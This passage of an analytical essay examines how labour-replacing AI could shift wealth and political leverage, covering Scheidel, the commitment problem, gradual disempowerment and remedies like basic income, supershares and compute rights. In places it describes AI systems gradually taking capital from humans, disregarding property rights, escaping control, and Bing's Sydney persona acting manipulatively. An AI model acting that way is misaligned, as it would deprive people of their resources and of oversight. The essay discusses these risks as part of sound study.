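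But $140 billion was only about 9% of the company. Much of the rest belonged to investors, including Amazon and Google, which were among the richest companies in the world before Anthropic existed. Anthropic also rose by recruiting scarce researchers, and Laine's argument is about what happens when researchers are no longer scarce. Its success shows that newcomers can make fortunes during the transition to labour-replacing AI, but not whether they could still make them afterwards.

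New fortunes might keep appearing because value moves to whatever is scarce. If AI made legal and office work almost free, law firms would lose much of their income, while owners of chip factories, power lines and rare minerals would gain. These are all forms of capital, but they have different owners, who would compete with one another. Existing investors could still buy into the newly scarce assets if they recognised them early enough. Turnover would also slow if technology matured and the same few things stayed scarce.

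Cheap AI could also weaken an advantage the rich have now. A landlord with good lawyers can drag out a case until the tenant runs out of money. A tenant with an AI lawyer could answer every filing. The landlord could pay for a thousand times as many AI lawyers, but in an ordinary eviction case, more legal work stops helping at some point. In an election campaign or a takeover battle, where more effort keeps helping, the richer side would keep its advantage.

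Beren Millidge points out in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, but lost their dominance over the next century or two, peacefully in some countries. The best returns came from factories and railways rather than farmland, and many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. An aristocrat couldn't have bought a bit of everything, because most of the growth came from new firms that were hard to identify. Index funds have the same weakness today, since they mostly hold established companies.

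Readers objected that many heirs of the European nobility are still rich. Some are, but a family can stay comfortable for centuries after it has stopped running the country. A better reason for caution is that the industrialists' success changed who was at the top but left most of the population owning almost nothing. By Piketty's estimates, the richest 1% in Britain still owned about 70% of the country's wealth just before the First World War.

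Millidge's main concern is that people as a whole could lose their wealth to AI systems, as aristocrats lost theirs to industrialists. If independent AI systems understood the new economy better than their human owners did, they would find the best investments first and keep part of the gains. Kulveit finds this convincing and expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. One reader replied to Millidge that this wouldn't happen if AI systems were reliably loyal. It would be as if the aristocrats had employed industrialists who wanted only to enrich them. That is a good answer as long as the AI systems stay loyal, but their loyalty would also protect existing owners from human challengers.

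Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* criticises Trammell and Patel for assuming that property rights would survive. Mowshowitz doubts that AI systems much more capable than people would respect human ownership indefinitely, or that people could make sensible investment decisions in such a world. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on legal title to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. If Mowshowitz is right, today's billionaires could lose everything, but ordinary people would be no better placed to benefit.

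### War, revolution, collapse and plague

Laine doubts that governments would reduce inequality much after AI replaced human labour, partly because of *The Great Leveler*, a 2017 book by the historian Walter Scheidel. Scheidel argues that every large reduction in inequality has come from war with mass mobilisation, violent revolution, the collapse of a state or a deadly plague.

Some of the largest known reductions in inequality fit Scheidel's argument well. Wages rose in much of western Europe after the Black Death, and the fortunes of the rich shrank in many countries during and after the two world wars. But inequality has also fallen without war or revolution. Brazil's Gini coefficient dropped from about 0.58 in 2001 to about 0.53 in 2011. Scheidel could reply that this was a modest decline from a very high level. Finland is a stronger counterexample, because in a peaceful year its coefficient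 fell from about 0.51 before taxes and benefits to 0.27 after them.

Such welfare states reduced inequality through politics, even if Western governments built them because they feared socialist revolution, as Carvalho argues. A defender of Scheidel could reply that violence made them possible. But if every reform that followed a war or a threat counts as a result of violence, hardly any 20th-century reform could count against the theory. Sweden fought in neither world war, although it mobilised to defend itself in the second, and it still became one of the world's most equal countries.

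Most of Scheidel's evidence also comes from societies in which few people could vote and governments could not practically tax incomes. It is therefore weak evidence of what a modern electorate would do, even though it spans thousands of years. His claim is best read as a warning that large, peaceful reductions in inequality are rare.

If Scheidel is nevertheless right, the outlook is worse than Laine suggests, because AI would weaken most of these causes. The Black Death raised wages by making workers scarce, but if machines did the work, a plague wouldn't make the survivors' labour more valuable. Governments with automated armies would have little reason to make concessions to soldiers, and surveillance could prevent revolutions. The collapse of a state could still wipe out fortunes, but it might also shut down the machines that everyone relied on for food and electricity.

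Trammell and Patel think that redistribution would become easier in one respect, as long as democracy lasted. Governments now limit taxes partly because they want people to work hard and start companies, and in a fully automated economy neither would matter. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Alexander thinks it "pretty likely" that governments would step in, since even voters who oppose wealth taxes today might change their minds if they saw immortal plutocrats who don't work. Mowshowitz also expects massive redistribution if voters stay in control, but he doesn't expect them to once they have neither economic nor military power.

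## Could votes, ownership and rights replace the leverage of labour?

Hopes of redistribution after labour-replacing AI depend largely on voters staying in control. The best reason for optimism is that pensioners already defend their benefits without any work to withhold. Pensioners are a minority and need working voters to agree to pay them, whereas people who relied on such payments would be the majority if AI did most paid work. Nearly every voter would then want payments from the owners of capital, and would have good reason to vote against a party that promised to end them, because most voters would be poor without them.

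Such voters would have powers that don't come from labour. They could tax owners, break up companies and, as voters in many American towns already have, restrict data centres. Owners might also resist less as the economy grew, because providing a comfortable income for everyone would take a shrinking share of it.

But today's pensioners live in a society that still depends on workers. The people who pay for pensions expect to receive them later, and many have parents who already do, whereas the owner of a data centre will never need a basic income. If a government cancelled elections today, it would face strikes, unpaid taxes and empty offices, so workers' leverage protects pensioners' votes as well as their own.

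Democracies often fail even when workers have leverage. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a study in which only a fifth of democracies that had started to decline avoided a breakdown. Economic development made a decline less likely to start but did not help to stop one. It is harder to tell whether democracy could last without workers' leverage, because no country has tried.

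Owners would also have more to lose from elections. Von Knebel draws on the political scientist Carles Boix, who argued that elites accept democracy more readily when incomes are fairly equal, because voters then demand less redistribution, and when they can move their capital abroad, because that limits how heavily governments can tax it. AI would probably make incomes less equal. A government that stopped capital from leaving, as it might have to do to fund a basic income, would give owners another reason to oppose elections.

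### The commitment problem

When British rule in India ended in 1947, more than 500 princes still governed about two fifths of the territory. The new government needed them to join India peacefully, so it promised them tax-free annual payments and wrote the promise into the constitution. Once the princes had handed over their lands and troops, they had little left to bargain with. In 1970 the government tried to end the payments, but the Supreme Court blocked it. Indira Gandhi then won a large majority, and in 1971 Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the payments.

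This is a commitment problem: one side makes a promise to people who have leverage, and has no reason to keep it once the leverage is gone. A basic income could fail in the same way. The costs here are invented, as percentages of national output:

1. **People bargain while they have leverage.** The payment would cost the government 20 and a general strike would cost it 50, so it agrees to pay.

2. **AI takes over the work.** A strike now costs the government 2. Breaking the promise would save it 20.

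3. **Everyone can see this coming.** The promise is therefore worth little from the start, even if the ministers who make it are sincere, because their successors will gain by breaking it. A promise of 40 would be even less believable, since breaking it would save more.

4. **People ask for a way to enforce the promise.** They might want a vote, a right they can defend in court, or shares that pay them directly. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, this is why the vote was worth more to protesters than a promise of poor relief.

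5. **The means of enforcement also need protection.** Somebody has to hold the election, obey the court and recognise the shares. If the government did these things only because it feared a strike, they would fail when the strike lost its force.

Elections have other supports. Rival politicians and companies may prefer to settle disputes by voting, because losing an election is safer than losing a fight. That reason doesn't depend on anyone's labour, but they could get the same benefit from an electorate of a few thousand owners, much as England's landowners settled disputes in Parliament for generations while most men had no vote. Officials and soldiers may refuse to help a government that cancels an election, as long as they are human. Many people, including some in power, also believe in democracy for its own sake, and that belief would matter more after labour-replacing AI.

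The Indian case is stronger evidence against relying on constitutional guarantees than against relying on votes. The princes were a small, rich minority, and an elected majority stopped their payments. People on a basic income would be the majority, so a government that wanted to stop their payments would first have to make sure they couldn't vote it out.

Some workers have already used their leverage to limit automation. Dorrell describes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* how American dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries in 2024. They didn't get it, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and stopped studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. But contracts like these expire, and the workers then have to bargain again with whatever leverage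 they have left.

### Institutions that run on people

Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could lose influence over institutions even if nobody broke a promise to them. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also just by being necessary. An army needs recruits who are fit to fight, and a company needs customers with money, so neither can ignore human needs altogether. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this second kind of influence because we have never seen institutions without it.

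Consumers decide much of what companies make by what they buy. Their spending accounts for about 70% of American GDP. If people lost their wages, and owners or AI systems did most of the spending, companies would have less reason to make what everyone else wanted. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but direct a shrinking part of the economy, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food or energy.

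Their argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI systems can now create and pass on ideas themselves. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney shows how the process might work, but it is little evidence that culture is escaping human control, because the harm was small and people did most of the spreading.

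Governments could lose their need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI might write and interpret laws too complex for anyone to follow unaided. Citizens could still elect politicians, but those politicians would then approve AI advice they couldn't assess.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another, for instance by having the state redistribute income, moves the problem to the second institution. A state that paid everyone's income would make up for their lost wages but gain leverage over them. If people asked the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, officials would gain power over what they could read. Companies could meanwhile spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Each loss of influence would make the others harder to reverse.

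Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process could become irreversible and even end in human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. A government that followed AI advice on everything but could still dismiss its AI advisers would not meet that standard.

### Would people let it happen?

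Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts of a gradual slide towards catastrophe include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that hardly anyone in them organises against it. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do well before it happens, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The resulting upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", could slow AI down, redirect it or start a serious conflict.

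The votes against data centres support him, and so does the history of the British monarchy. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, so formal power can outlive real power, but the kings noticed they were losing it. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him.

Jedlička's objection is a reason to think people are less likely to lose power quietly, but it doesn't show that they would win the conflict. Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance might fail because companies and states that refused to replace people would lose to those that replaced them.

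*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers such scenarios about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power in a few hands, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since AI systems that reliably did what people wanted might govern better than selfish and badly informed humans. The podcaster Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, a related question: if people own all the AI systems, and therefore the profits, in what sense have they lost economic power?

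A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied to similar criticism in the discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, arguing that even if everyone had a completely loyal AI representative, the representatives might not solve problems that require cooperation. If towns in an arms race each sent a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might agree a treaty or just invent better threats, and the co-author isn't sure which would happen.

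The figure of one tenth is only a guess. The distinction also matters less to most people's leverage than it seems, because they would lose it whether institutions drifted away from them or a few people seized control. Wiblin's question has a similar difficulty, because "people" could own every AI system in the world even if there were only a handful of owners.

### Is it enough to own capital?

A person needs $600,000 invested at a 5% return to live on $30,000 a year. If automation raised the return to 20%, $150,000 would be enough. Many people with modest savings could then live off their investments, but the quarter of Americans who have no wealth could not.

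Savers would also have to keep what they owned. Most shares exist only as entries in a database, so owners rely on accurate records and on courts that enforce them. Easily made forgeries of documents, voices and video would make fraud easier, although AI could also help banks catch it. Losing savings would be much worse than it is now, because people without wages couldn't replace them. Owners would therefore still rely on the state, and without wages they would rely even more on its protection of their property.

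In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge argues that people would lose their economic power even if nobody stole anything. If independent AI systems kept and reinvested 1% of the value in each round of investment, the human share of capital would halve after 69 rounds. If they kept 10%, it would halve after about seven. People might lose control sooner, because managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would widen that gap.

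Millidge concludes that people can't keep control of a growing economy unless they capture all of its value. That is too strong, because value can also flow back to people. If, in each round, 1% of human capital passed to AI systems and the government took back 9% of the AI systems' capital, the human share would settle at 90%. But this requires a government that can tax AI systems and wants to return the money to people, so people's ownership of capital would be safe only if they also kept political power. Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power.

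His remedy is to avoid building AI that can pursue its own goals over long periods. He sees little commercial reason to build it, since companies prefer systems they can control. Some readers objected that an employee who can carry out a long project is worth more than one who can't. The trend supports them, since Growiec and colleagues cite a measurement that the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. A system can work on a long task without having goals of its own, but companies clearly want AI that can do more than short tasks.

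### What the remedies would restore

A remedy can give states and firms a reason to invest in people, give people something they can withhold, or give people money. Most popular proposals do only the last.

| Remedy | Incentive to invest in people | Leverage for people | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | None | None, and the state gains leverage over recipients | No permanent national scheme |
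| Public wealth fund | None | Little if the government controls the fund | Norway and Alaska have funds built on oil; funds built on AI are proposals |
| Individual shares | None | Some if the shares carry votes | Small American accounts for children; larger schemes are proposals |
| Constitutional guarantee | None | Some while courts are independent | Some constitutions promise social security, with limits |
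| Rights to compute | Little | Potentially a lot if people control the chips | Proposals |
| AI that assists workers | Strong while people add value | Strong while people add value | On sale alongside AI that replaces workers |

**Basic income.** Growiec and colleagues reported in September 2026 that no country had adopted a permanent universal basic income, although trials had generally improved people's well-being without making them work much less. Dorrell notes that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton have all endorsed the idea. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested a special tax on AI companies in May 2025. None of these statements obliges any company to pay.

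A government could also let a basic income shrink relative to the economy without cancelling it. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. If the payments began at 20% of national income and never rose while the economy grew by 10% a year, they would fall below 8% of national income after ten years and to about 3% after twenty. Recipients might still live comfortably on that smaller share.

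**Shares and public funds.** Under universal basic capital, each person receives a share of the income from capital, so their payment rises automatically as capital grows. One version would require large companies to transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Growiec and colleagues think such a scheme, or a basic income funded by taxes on capital, has the best chance of reducing inequality permanently. They warn that people must not be able to sell their holdings. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many people sold theirs cheaply.

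A 2025 US law took a small step in this direction by putting $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. At a 7% return, that would grow to about $3,400 by the child's 18th birthday, which is far too little to live on.

A state can keep a public fund intact while cutting the payments from it. Alaska's constitution protects the capital in the state's oil fund but not the yearly dividend to residents. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he had the power to do so. Shares that people held in their own names would be harder to take away. If those shares carried votes, the holders could also replace a company's directors, which people who only receive a dividend can't do.

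**Constitutional rights.** Drago and Laine suggest that constitutions could require governments to meet people's basic needs. Existing guarantees are often qualified. South Africa's constitution guarantees access to food, water and social security, but only requires the state to act within its available resources. A stronger guarantee would help because a government would need more than an ordinary majority to remove it. India's princes, for example, kept their payments for about two decades after they had lost their leverage.

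Drago and Laine also want to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Such laws could block the most direct way for AI systems to accumulate capital, but they wouldn't stop a human director from following an AI system's instructions on every decision.

**Compute.** Drago and Laine hope that people will eventually have powerful AI chips at home, as they now have computers. Growiec and colleagues list state-issued permits for compute and robots among the proposals they survey. Unlike a basic income, rights to compute could give people a new way to strike. In the example economy based on Restrepo's model, a general strike barely reduces output. But if ordinary people controlled 3,000 of the economy's 10,000 units of compute and switched them off, output would fall by 29%.

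Owning AI chips would give people leverage only if they controlled the chips themselves, because a government that gave everyone a quota in its own data centre could cut it off. Millions of small owners would also have to act together, and they would need new chips every few years from companies that could refuse to sell. Home chips are also less efficient, because a data centre can keep its machines busy by pooling requests from many users. Even so, this proposal comes closest to replacing the leverage that labour gave people.

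If companies built AI that needed human partners, employers would still gain by training people. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) expresses scepticism about this approach because the paper considers the distinction between assisting and automating vague. A machine may next replace the skills it assists today. The paper argues instead for changing an economic system that concentrates the wealth from automation in a few hands.

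### Drago and Laine's programme

Drago and Laine combine several of these remedies in a programme to "avert, diffuse and democratise". They don't think better institutions would be enough, because the intelligence curse would weaken governments' incentives while people were still trying to reform them.

The first part, "avert", is meant to prevent catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes control. Drago and Laine fear that such a disaster would lead governments to tightly restrict AI, leaving the economy's most valuable technology in very few hands. They want governments to fund protective technology on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines. Their list includes screening synthetic DNA orders, testing wastewater for new diseases and using AI to rewrite insecure software.

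"Diffuse" means spreading AI widely and keeping people useful for as long as possible. Small firms could adapt AI models to their own knowledge and keep control of their data. Price also affects how widely AI spreads, because a system that costs $20,000 a year is cheap for a company that wants to replace an employee but too expensive for most employees to buy themselves. In the long run, Drago and Laine imagine each person having AI agents with a detailed model of their judgement and taste that earn an income for them.

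"Democratise" covers campaign finance reform, stronger laws against corruption, and courts and parliaments that work fast enough to check a government using AI. Politicians could also use AI to learn what citizens think in far more detail than opinion polls provide, and citizens could use it to find out who lobbied for a law.

The second part is the only one that directly restores the incentive to invest in people, and Drago and Laine admit that it won't last forever. In April 2025 they expected it to work for at least a few years, but AI has since become much better at freelance projects, so it may not work for long. Personal agents are a doubtful long-term solution, because Restrepo's ceiling on wages would also apply to what people earned from their judgement. An agent's owner would also need to own compute or rent it from companies that could run their own agents.

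The programme is more convincing as a way to gain time. Each extra year that employers need people gives voters another year to bargain for shares, compute or constitutional rights. The programme is also risky, because spreading powerful AI gives dangerous people access to it too, so the protective technology would have to arrive first.

### Competition between states

A country that looked after its people could fall behind one that didn't. Drago and Laine take an example from MacInnes and colleagues, in which states had to adopt whatever won wars, whether or not it was good for their people. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, so mass infantry replaced the elite, power spread more widely and inequality fell.

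Spending on people would slow a state's growth, but spending a small share of its income would slow it only slightly. If machines earn 20% a year, and a state spends 10% of its income on people and reinvests the rest, its economy grows by 18% a year. After 40 years it is about half the size of the economy of a rival that spends nothing on people. If the state spends only 1%, its economy ends up about 6% smaller than the rival's, and by then that 1% is worth nearly 14 times the state's entire original output.

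Competition is therefore a poor excuse for neglecting people in a very rich automated economy. The early years would be harder, because 1% of today's output wouldn't support a population without wages. A state with a smaller economy can still survive, as North Korea has beside far richer neighbours, because attacking it would be so risky. But if AI gave the leading state a way to overcome such defences, even a short delay could be dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that the countries where people have the least power might end up with the strongest economies.

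### People outside the countries that own AI

People in countries without data centres or AI companies can't vote for the governments that tax the AI industry. If AI replaced the exports that depend on cheap labour, these people would also have little to sell. Growiec and colleagues note that if machines could do all the work, the world might need a basic income paid across borders, but no existing institution could collect the money for it.

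Current spending suggests how much foreigners could expect from benevolence alone. Rich countries spend roughly 8% of GDP on public pensions for people who can vote. In 2024 the main donor governments gave about a third of 1% of national income in foreign aid. Pensioners have also paid into the system and have relatives who would otherwise have to support them, so votes don't explain the whole difference. Laine's billionaires would still have to be about three times as generous with their wealth as these governments are with their income.

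Poorer countries could buy part of the AI economy while they still have something to sell. Technology-related companies make up 32% of a leading index of world shares, according to *From the J Curve to the L Curve*, published by the Swiss business school IMD. A pension fund in Nairobi can buy that index as easily as one in New York. The "supershares" could also help if companies had to contribute in proportion to their sales in each country, because they couldn't then reduce their contribution by moving their headquarters abroad.

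But foreign owners depend on the goodwill of the country that holds their assets. In 2022, Western governments froze around $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in response to its invasion of Ukraine. A Kenyan pension fund would have done nothing comparable, but its savers would have no vote in the country whose courts decided whether they still owned their shares.
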